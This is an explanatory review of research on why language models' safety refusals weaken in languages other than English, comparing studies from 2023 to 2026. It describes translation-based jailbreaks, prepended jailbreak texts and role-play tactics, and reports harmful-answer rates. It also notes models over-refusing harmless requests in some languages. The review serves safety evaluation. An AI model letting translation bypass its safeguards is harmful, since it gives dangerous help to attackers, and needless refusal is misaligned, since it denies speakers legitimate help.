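# Why the safety behaviour of language models weakens outside English, and how to close the gaps

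## How models are made safe and how languages differ in data

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta offer these models as assistants and train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This training has worked best in English. Researchers have often found that models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language, especially one with little text online. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 drew wide attention to the problem. The size of the difference depends on the model, the language and the kind of request, and models sometimes do worse in English.

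### The stages, and where English dominates

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The model gets nearly all of its ability in any language from this stage, and English makes up the largest share of the text. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl's free archive of web pages. English accounted for 43.37% of a crawl from early 2025, against 4.64% for Spanish and 4.52% for French, according to *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025). W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys web technology, put English at 49.5% of websites.

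Models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word stays whole, while a word from a language that is rare in the training data tends to break into many small chunks. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) lists this fragmentation among the reasons safety training carries over poorly to some languages.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers next fine-tune it on requests paired with good replies. For harmful requests, the good reply is usually a refusal. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that most existing safety examples are in English or Chinese. Public datasets described as multilingual can contain little data in any one language. For *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha,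 Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets for their content in Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a collection with 14 languages and 20,000 examples may have only a few hundred prompts in one of those languages, all machine-translated and checked by one person. They found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Developers also have private data, which may be better.

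The next stage is training on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. This requires many people who can judge answers in the language concerned. Lemofouet and colleagues, whose review covers 50 studies, conclude that developers set up this training mainly for English and that many other languages have little or none of it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, describe a mismatch between pretraining, where a model acquires its languages, and later safety training, which concentrates on English. If that is right, a model can learn enough Thai to answer a harmful request without having had much training to refuse one in Thai.

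Many developers pair the finished model with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe so that the system can block the unsafe ones. This classifier also needs labelled examples, and Lemofouet and colleagues report that classifiers built around English tend to miss harms particular to a region.

Human review is the last layer. Before release, testers try to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming. After release, reviewers can read conversations that users or classifiers have flagged. Figures on reviewers by language are hard to find, but there are some on red-teaming. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranking models with published developer reports. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Meta's report on Llama 3, for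 example, gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of which have plenty of data. Developers may have done more than they reported.

### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

A language's resource level is how much digital text and labelled data it has. Researchers most often estimate it from the language's share of the Common Crawl archive. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) introduced the cut-offs that Deng and colleagues and others adopted, which class a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. French and Spanish are high-resource, Arabic (0.66% in the early 2025 crawl) and Hindi (0.20%) are medium-resource, and Swahili, Tamil, Urdu and Burmese are low-resource. The 2023 paper also had an "extremely low" level for languages below 0.01%, which most later work on safety includes in "low".

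These shares have little to do with how many people speak a language. Yoruba has about 47 million speakers but only 0.0009% of the crawl, so there are some 48,000 pages in English for every page in Yoruba. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) compares Tamil, which has 86.7 million speakers and counts as low-resource, with Italian, which has 66.8 million and counts as high-resource. Wikipedia has the same mismatch on a smaller scale. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) gives 10.7 gigabytes of text for English, 108 megabytes for Hausa, 54.4 for Swahili, 18 for Amharic and 3.71 for Oromo, the last two being among the main languages of Ethiopia.

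An older scheme sorts languages into six classes, from 0 to 5. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, placed about 2,500 languages on two axes. For unlabelled text they counted Wikipedia pages. For labelled data, meaning text that people have annotated for some task, they counted entries in two large catalogues of language datasets. The groups that emerged look like this:

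| Class | Their name for it | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Amharic, Swahili, Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Korean, Russian |
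| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Arabic |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages and has almost no data, labelled or unlabelled. Classes 3 and 4 differ mainly in how much labelled data they have, which matters for safety because every stage after pretraining depends on examples that people have written or judged.

The two schemes do not always agree. Arabic is a "Winner" in one and medium-resource in the other. Swahili is low-resource by web share, yet Onuoha and colleagues treat it as a middle case because it appears in more datasets than Hausa does. Languages near a cut-off also change category between papers. Deng and colleagues listed Bengali as low-resource and Indonesian as medium-resource in 2023, while *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) lists Bengali as medium and Indonesian as high. Two papers that report results for "low-resource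 languages" may therefore cover different languages.

The web share is also a rough measure in other ways. Common Crawl runs a language detector over HTML pages and counts each page under its main language. The detector recognises 160 languages, so any other language gets no share, however much its speakers write. The share also doesn't measure quality. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in low- and medium-resource languages is more often pornography or gibberish, and the clean text in low-resource languages often comes from a few sources such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records. Scripture and parliamentary debate teach a model little about how people today ask about drugs or threaten a neighbour. Even so, *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that web text is a better guide than the Wikipedia counts behind the six classes.

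The newest attempt at a finer measure is an index from Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, that scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on text collections, models, benchmarks, translated text, grammars and dictionaries. Almost three quarters score below 10. Massoud and Ahmadi also found that papers in the field have applied "low-resource" or a similar label to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. The label is too loose to explain much by itself, but it is adequate for sorting results.

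### Measuring the gap

To test a model, researchers send it a set of harmful requests and have people or another model label the answers. The harmful-answer rate is the share of these requests that the model answers harmfully. It often appears in papers as the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and over-refusal is declining a harmless one, such as a question about storing bleach safely. The safety gap is the harmful-answer rate in a given language minus the rate in English on matched requests, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model is less safe in that language.

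A small or negative gap can still mislead. The numbers below are invented, for one model and four languages:

| Language | Harmful-answer rate | Unusable answers to harmful requests | Over-refusal | Harmless requests answered well | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 0% | 5% | 95% | n/a |
| Language A | 20% | 2% | 6% | 90% | +16 |
| Language B | 1% | 0% | 96% | 4% | −3 |
| Language C | 2% | 95% | 2% | 3% | −2 |

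Of the three languages, only A has a real safety problem, and it is also the only one in which the model is useful. Judged by the gap alone, the model appears safer in B and C than in English because it refuses nearly every request in B and can interpret almost none in C, where it produces gibberish or irrelevant replies. Speakers of B and C therefore have no working assistant.

Deng and colleagues found results close to those of Language C. They sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, with invalid covering incoherent or irrelevant replies. On 315 harmful requests in Bengali, Meta's Llama2-chat had a harmful-answer rate of 1.27%, close to its 0.63% in English, but 40.63% of its Bengali answers were invalid. Vicuna, an open model without specific safety training, answered harmfully 57.14% of the time in English and 23.49% in Bengali, a safety gap of minus 34 points, but 74.60% of its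 Bengali answers were invalid. If invalid answers are excluded in both languages, the harmful share rises to 60.2% in English and 92.5% in Bengali, and the gap becomes plus 32 points. The first calculation describes what a Bengali speaker would have encountered at the time, but the second is probably the better warning of what happens if the model's Bengali improves and nobody adds safety training.

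Tests with harmless requests can partly distinguish these cases. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a harmless task in many African languages and checked whether it replied in the language of the prompt. It did in Swahili, but in Oromo, Tigrinya and Fon it often refused, misunderstood or replied in English. Their score combines these failures, so it cannot separate over-refusal from incomprehension.

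Average safety scores can also hide poor results in individual languages. Yong and colleagues re-examined an earlier test that scored models on harmlessness in ten languages, where higher is safer. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.56 against 82.17 for Google's PaLM-2, but in its worst language it scored 62.6, while PaLM-2 scored 70.1 in its own worst language. Vicuna averaged 69.32 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali.

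### How much safety research looks beyond English

The same paper mainly surveys safety research. Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic body for language processing, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read nearly 300, discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, and recorded the topic and languages of the rest. If a paper did not name its language, they identified it from the datasets. Two annotators labelled samples separately, and their average agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the question.

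| Year | English only | Another language, or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

The totals are 169 papers on English alone and 49 on everything else. Yong and colleagues describe the gap as widening, and in absolute numbers it did, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share in the last column hardly changed after 2022, and the early years have too few papers to show a trend. Research beyond English started from almost nothing and grew about as fast as research on English.

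The 49 papers also cover most languages in little depth. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appear mainly in broad comparisons. For example, the only paper that includes Afrikaans covers roughly 30 languages. A comparison of that size can show that a model does badly in Afrikaans, but it leaves little room to investigate why.

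The search method could bias the count in either direction. Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so a wider search might well have found a larger English share. But the keyword filter would have missed a paper on hate speech in Hausa or Amharic if its abstract didn't use the word "safety".

Of the papers that studied only English, 50.6% never name the language, while every paper on another language, or on several, does. Readers of those English-only papers have to check the datasets to learn that a finding about "language models" is a finding about English. This difference in reporting depends less on the choice of venue.

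## Translated requests from the GPT-4 test of 2023 to 79 languages in 2026

### GPT-4 and the 79% figure

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) of Brown University describe a short experiment in which they used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as harmful if it engaged with the request on topic, and as unclear if it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused. GPT-4's harmful-answer rate was 0.96% in English and 79% in low-resource languages, and the second figure is the best-known number in this field. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing.

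The 79% figure is the share of requests that got a harmful answer when translated into at least one of four low-resource languages. The rate for each language alone was lower.

| Group in the paper | Harmful-answer rate by language | At least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.9%, Guarani 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Medium-resource | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 21.9% |
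| High-resource | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Mandarin 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 11.0% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works in any language raises the success rate quickly as languages are added. Suppose three languages each get harmful answers to 30% of requests, and the failures are independent. The chance that all three answers are safe is 0.7³, or 0.343, so at least one is harmful for about 66% of requests. At GPT-4's rates in the four low-resource languages, independent failures would have given a combined rate of 84%. The actual rate was lower but fairly close, so the failures overlapped only somewhat more than chance would produce.

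The 79% figure is a fair estimate of the risk from an attacker, who can try four languages and keep whichever answer works. The rate was 53% for a speaker who used only Zulu and 16% for one who used only Guarani, and the average over the four languages was 35%. The paper's abstract gives the 79% without explaining how it was counted, and later work, including the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, tends to repeat it that way.

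The low rates in Hmong and Guarani are misleading in the same way as Vicuna's in Bengali. About two thirds of the answers in each language were unclear, often because GPT-4 just identified the language or translated the request into English. It refused only 4.6% of the Hmong requests. Excluding unclear answers, the harmful share is 86% in Hmong, higher than the 76% in Zulu.

Researchers also dispute how harmful the "harmful" answers were. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found that the answers were generally empty or incoherent. The original paper printed the beginning of one alarming answer, but the full answers they obtained contained nothing anyone could act on. They also criticised AdvBench for repetition, since 24 of its 520 requests are for the same kind of weapon.

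Their alternative scores a refusal as zero and any other answer as the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. A rambling answer to a dangerous question therefore scores almost zero. Yong, Menghini and Bach did set nonsense aside, but being on topic is still a much lower bar than being useful, and they noted that the translated answers had less detail than those from a successful English jailbreak. Their result is good evidence that GPT-4 often failed to refuse in these languages, but much weaker evidence of how far the answers would have helped a criminal.

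### Attackers and people writing in their own language

Shortly afterwards Deng and colleagues, a group centred on Alibaba, published a test that treated these two kinds of user separately. Some people translate a request to get past a safeguard, which Deng and colleagues called the intentional case. Many more write in Thai or Bengali because it is their language, including people in distress who ask about self-harm, and the group called this case unintentional.

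The MultiJail dataset began with a pilot of 15 harmful requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, machine-translated into 30 languages. ChatGPT's harmful-answer rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. Fifteen requests are too few for a reliable rate, so the full dataset adds the opening messages of 300 red-teaming conversations published by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages, three from each resource level, and other native speakers checked a sample, with a target of 97% correct. Many later studies have reused MultiJail.

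*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) reports severe mistranslations in MultiJail, even though native speakers translated it. It also reports that 22 of 61 model configurations failed more often in English than in low-resource languages.

Deng and colleagues sent the translated requests unchanged for the unintentional case and put a well-known English jailbreak text in front of each one for the intentional case. GPT-4 graded English translations of the answers. In the pilot, its labels had closely matched human ones, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

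| Model and condition | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, request alone | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4, request alone | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 27.3% |
| ChatGPT, with jailbreak text | 72.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak text | 28.3% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 44.8% | 79.0% |

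For people who simply write in their own language, harmful answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Bengali accounts for much of that difference, at least for ChatGPT, which gave harmful answers 28.3% of the time in Bengali but only 7.9% in Swahili and 8.6% in Javanese. Both were well below the 18.1% in Thai, a medium-resource language. A language's share of the web is a rough guide to how often answers will be harmful, and it can be badly wrong for a particular language.

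With the jailbreak text, the choice of language mattered much less, because the English rate was already so high. Deng and colleagues also tried translating the jailbreak text itself. ChatGPT's average outside English then fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, below its 72.1% in English. They suspect that it could not fully follow the long instruction in the other languages. (The 79.0% in the bottom row has nothing to do with the 79.0% of the Brown experiment. It covers nine languages and a jailbreak text, and the match is a coincidence.)

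Machine translation was not the main source of the gap in these nine languages. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with Google's, ChatGPT's average rate of harmful answers rose from 10.2% to 11.2%.

The two experiments used the same version of GPT-4, so their results can be compared directly. In Bengali the rates were 12.7% in Deng's test and 13.3% in the Brown test, in Arabic 3.5% and 3.7%, and in Chinese 3.5% and 2.7%. The results differed most in Thai, at 5.1% and 10.4%. This is decent agreement, given that the requests and graders were different. The gap between "about 10%" and "79%" comes mostly from the choice of languages, since Deng's test included none like Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and from counting a request as a success if any of four attempts worked.

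A third test from the same months, XSafety, gave similar results. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) introduced this ten-language test in *All Languages Matter*, and the scores for ChatGPT, PaLM-2 and Vicuna given earlier come from it. It has 2,800 items per language on 14 issues, from insults to crime, most of them from a Chinese test set that professional translators then corrected. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of items in English and an average of 15.9% in the other nine languages, with Bengali the worst. All ten languages are among the world's most widely used, so the gap was not confined to languages with few speakers. ChatGPT also did most of the grading, and human checkers agreed with it 88.5% of the time, so the error in rates this small could be large.

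### Ten models in 79 languages

The broadest test so far dates from October 2026. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, covers ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It reports a translation bypass rate, which is the share of requests handled safely in English that get a harmful answer once translated. An invented count for one model and one language shows how this works:

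| | Harmful answer in translation | Safe answer in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer in English | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Harmful answer in English | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

The bypass rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%. The harmful-answer rate is 57 out of 200, or 28.5%, in the other language and 10% in English, so the safety gap is 18.5 points. The bypass rate has the advantage of excluding requests that the model already answers harmfully in English, where translation is not the cause.

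The bypass rate also leaves out the eight requests that became safer in translation, so it can never fall below zero, even for a model that is safer outside English. Inconsistency between languages alone raises it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the 200 requests in each language, but ten requests get a harmful answer only in English and another ten only in translation. Its safety gap is zero, but its bypass rate is 5.6%.

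Migone found mean bypass rates from 21.9% to 44.4% across the ten models. Even the best model gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the translated requests that it had handled safely in English. The kind of inconsistency just described could explain part of these rates, but probably not most of them.

The source has a commercial interest in a large gap. Welo Data (2026) lists Fernando Migone as vice-president of research and innovation at the company, a division of Welocalize that supplies multilingual data for training AI. In November 2025, Welo Data announced what appears to be an earlier version of the same study, with another employee, David Harper, as lead author. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) calls translation a "one-step, off-the-shelf jailbreak vector", urges businesses to demand multilingual audits and offers the company's help with evaluation. However,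 the 2026 paper is much more careful than the marketing, and two of its main findings make the headline numbers harder to use.

Bypasses are concentrated in some language families, and the pattern is broadly similar across models. In the 2025 account, these were the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families, whose mostly African languages had 60 to 90% higher odds of an unsafe answer than low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the unsafe share divided by the safe share, so if the Indo-European rate of unsafe answers were 20%, the rate for the other two families would be about 29 to 32%. Word order, the only grammatical feature the company tested, made no difference.

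But the families with the most bypasses may also be the ones that machine translation handles worst. Migone says that the shared ordering is confounded with degenerate translations, which are too broken to convey the request. A high rate for a family could then reflect the translation software as much as the models. The differences between models are better supported. According to the 2025 account, all ten received identical prompts, so bad translation can't by itself explain why one model does worse than another in a given family. Those differences remained significant under every control in the paper.

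The second finding is that the ranking of the models depends on how the count is restricted to requests that were safe in English. Migone tried three of the several reasonable methods, all of which estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between them, although the answers were the same.

Suppose model X handles 180 of 200 requests safely in English but fails on 45 of those in translation, a bypass rate of 25%. Model Y handles only 100 safely in English and fails on 22 of those in translation, a rate of 22%, so Y appears safer. Both models handled the same 100 requests safely in English. If X fails on 15 of these in translation, its rate on the shared set is 15% against Y's 22%, and the order is reversed. X's other 30 failures were on difficult requests that Y did not handle safely even in English. A buyer who ranks models by bypass rate could therefore be misled, because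 each model's rate is based on a different set of requests.

### Why the figures differ so much

A much smaller test from September 2026 found a far lower rate of harmful answers. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran 75 requests from HarmBench, another English test set, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model gave no harmful answers in English, but gave 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, with between five and eight in each language. Of these 35 answers, 24 came from a subset of 25 requests labelled contextual in HarmBench.

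A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the significance test treats the 375 answers as independent when they come from the same 75 requests, each in five translations. The individual rates are very uncertain. For example, six of the 25 answers to contextual requests in Yoruba were labelled harmful, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 43.4%. A small safety classifier labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker has checked the labels.

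Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and considers the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the 79% counts requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages, while the 9.3% pools all the answers. The 2023 counterpart to the 9.3% is the 35% average over those four languages. If failures were independent, about 39% of requests would succeed against Llama in at least one of its five languages. The 35% and the 9.3% also cover different languages, such as Zulu and Hmong in the first and Hindi and Tagalog in the second. Only Bengali and Hindi appear in both tests. GPT-4's rates were 13.3% in Bengali and 6.5% in Hindi, and Llama's were 10.7% and 9.3%. These rates show no clear change, and the two models are very different.

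Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in four African languages. They used the 47 MultiJail requests that had survived machine translation best. With a single translated request, only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. A similar mismatch affects their comparison with 2023, when they give ChatGPT's Swahili rate as 83.49%. That figure is from Deng's test with the jailbreak text added. The rate for the request alone was 7.94%, so there was little or no fall in Swahili.

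The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4's rate was 53.1% in 2023, and the highest rate among these seven models was about a third of that. The requests and the grading differ, but the translations that Marx and Dunaiski kept were unusually good, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the lower rate. Developers have probably improved safety in the worst languages, but none of the 2026 tests repeats a 2023 test closely enough to measure by how much.

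Migone's rates are higher than those of the other 2026 tests for several likely reasons. Most of the 78 languages have less text online than Hindi or Swahili. The requests also cover more ground. The 14 categories listed in the 2025 account include medical advice and misinformation, and it includes some prompts that are controversial but not plainly harmful. A model can easily answer a medical question badly without having failed to refuse a harmful request. The automated grader also had only two labels, safe and unsafe, so it had to label gibberish as one or the other.

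The form of a request can reverse the safety gap between English and other languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares direct requests with requests wrapped in long role-play. Direct requests mostly drew more harmful answers outside English. With role-play, refusals in Bengali rose by 27.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 41.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The answers that did not refuse were also less harmful, scoring 51 on a 100-point scale for Llama, compared with 73 in English. The likely reason, which Deng and colleagues suggested in 2023, is that models follow elaborate instructions less competently in these languages. An average over both kinds of request could show almost no gap, because large gaps in opposite directions would cancel out.

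The same experiment also stopped every answer at 768 tokens. Because other scripts need more tokens for the same content, the limit cut off more of the answers outside English. An incomplete answer is less specific and less convincing, so it gets a lower harm score.

Some papers report the ratio of the success rate for translated requests to the rate for the English originals. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), this ratio was 2.4 to 4.4 on four open models. It depends heavily on the English rate. On GPT-4, the success rate rose 55-fold, from 0.96% in English to 53.1% in Zulu. Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers in English, so its ratio is undefined.

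## A study of 61 model configurations that separates the causes of failure

A harmful-answer rate combines largely unrelated factors, such as how cautious a model is in general, how hard the requests are, how well the model handles the language and how good the translations are. In May 2026, Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo of Stanford University tried to estimate these factors separately in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, the paper that reported the mistranslations in MultiJail.

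The study tested 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Most were the smaller, cheaper versions. Each model ran at up to four settings for how random its wording is, giving 61 combinations of model and setting, which the study calls configurations. Each configuration received all 315 MultiJail requests ten times in each of the ten languages, producing 1.9 million answers in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Its safe and unsafe labels matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time, though this check covered only 30 answers per language.

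### Scoring safety like an exam

A student who scores 70% on an easy exam may be weaker than one who scores 60% on a hard exam. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the full record of who got which question right. In the Stanford study the configurations are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one. The formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

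P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when ability (θ + δ) equals difficulty (β + γ + τ), and higher when ability is greater.

| Term | In an exam | In the Stanford study |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The student's general ability | How reliably the configuration answers safely |
| δ | How much better or worse this student does in this language | How much safer or less safe this configuration is in this language |
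| β | The difficulty of the question | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Extra difficulty of the whole exam in this language | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every request |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this one question in this language | Extra difficulty of this one request in this language |
| α | How sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

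English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Suppose a request has α = 1 and β = −1, which makes it fairly easy, and a configuration has θ + δ = 1.5 in both English and another language. In English, ability exceeds difficulty by 2.5, and P is 0.92. If the other language has γ = 0.3, the margin shrinks to 2.2 and P to 0.90. If this request also has τ = 1.0 in that language, the margin is 1.2 and P is 0.77. The chance of a harmful answer is then 23%, up from 8% in English, and most of the increase comes from τ, which is particular to this request, rather than from the language in general.

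Separating γ from τ requires an extra assumption. If every request is one unit harder in Bengali, the formula gives the same predictions whether γ is 1 and every τ is 0, or γ is 0 and every τ is 1. The Stanford group picked 40 requests as anchors, assumed that their τ was close to zero, and used them to estimate γ. Standard ways of choosing anchors didn't work, so the group devised its own and tested it on simulated data. When the simulation resembled the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong, depending on how many requests had a gap. When half the requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. The values of γ and τ are therefore less certain than the raw rates.

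The method predicts answers well. When the group hid a random fifth of the data, the method ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a simple table of how often each request got a safe answer in each language. When the group hid one whole language, the method scored 87.5%, compared with 70% for a configuration's average in the other languages. But when the group hid a whole model family, the simple table did slightly better than the method, with 86% against 83%.

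### Models that fail most often in English

For 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe of the ten languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. No GPT or Gemini configuration did worst in English. The 22 results are not all independent evidence, because the 16 Grok configurations are four models, each tested at four settings. Counting each model once gives six out of 16, about the same proportion.

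This reversal also appears in the raw rates, so it doesn't depend on the choice of anchors. Across all its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference was largest in the versions that answer without reasoning first, where the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% in the reasoning versions. DeepSeek also shows a reversal, but its harmful-answer rate was only about 3%.

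Complete failure to understand the request explains little of Grok's gap between English and the other languages. The Stanford group had another model look for answers that showed such a failure, such as a reply asking for a translation or one unrelated to the request. It flagged 4.0% of the answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali and English. Excluding these answers raised the Javanese rate from 15.4% to 16.1% and left English well ahead. The check would not have caught partial misunderstanding, because any answer that engaged with the content counted as understood.

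The reversal also appeared on XSafety, where most items come from a Chinese test set. This is some evidence against a second suspicion, that the MultiJail requests might work best in English because people wrote them in English and refined them against English-speaking models. The Stanford group also argues that awkward translation should make models less safe outside English, but it could just as easily weaken the translated requests and make models look less safe in English by comparison. Their better argument is that all five families received the same translations, and the GPT and Gemini configurations did not do worst in English.

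Other tests have also found reversals, though not always in the same models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese standard for generative AI and reported harmful-answer rates averaging 21.7 points higher in English than in Chinese. Nearly all of that gap comes from the reasoning model R1, whose rates differed by about 40 points on average. The gap for DeepSeek-V3 was under 4 points, and V3 was slightly safer in English in one of the four categories. A Chinese developer may well have done more safety training in Chinese, but that wouldn't explain why DeepSeek also did worse in English than in Javanese.

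In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where 1 is the safest score, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 across four languages including English. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both, and most other models did slightly worse on the four-language set. Grok therefore does not show a reversal on every test.

The most useful evidence on the cause comes from Korean. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project of the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on requests about national security and public safety. On 565 requests that had no local references and used tactics such as role-play and disguise, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. When the team removed the tactics and asked directly, the average difference fell to about 1 point. The five closed models from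 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but all five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points.

Lee and colleagues suggest that translation spoiled some of what made their English prompts work, because red-teamers had repeatedly refined those prompts on American models. This fits the results for the open models, where the reversal disappeared without the tactics. It explains less about the Stanford results, since most MultiJail requests are short and direct. For closed models, the team proposes that the Korean language makes them more cautious. Some models also refused harmless requests up to twice as often in Korean.

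DeepSeek V3.2 was one of the open models that complied more often with direct requests in Korean, whereas the Stanford group found DeepSeek least safe in English. The two studies used different requests and different measures, and complying with a request is not always harmful. Still, the two results are a reason not to describe a whole model family as "safer in English" or "safer outside it". The Stanford group says it tested only closed models, although DeepSeek publishes its weights. It tested no models from Meta, Mistral or Alibaba, and the Korean results suggest that open models could behave differently.

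The paper on the Korean test also reran MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The harmful-answer rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in the high-resource group, a difference that could be due to chance. Three models had large gaps: Llama 3.1-8B at 17.4 points, EXAONE 3.5-7.8B, a Korean model, at 9.4, and Mistral Large 3 at 8.8. The other ten had gaps within 3 points in either direction. The high-resource group combines English with Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, so this comparison could miss a reversal specific to English. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on it. Even so, the gap that Deng and colleagues measured in 2023 seems to have mostly closed on these requests for many newer models.

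Nobody has yet shown what causes the reversal in Grok. The Stanford group suggests that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, but it did not examine the models' internals or propose a mechanism.

### The requests with the largest gaps

The Stanford group sent each request ten times, so it could also measure how consistent the answers were. A configuration was more likely to give a mix of safe and unsafe answers to the same request in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in the high-resource languages. A test that sends each request only once is therefore less precise in these languages, and someone who repeats a refused request is more likely to get a different answer.

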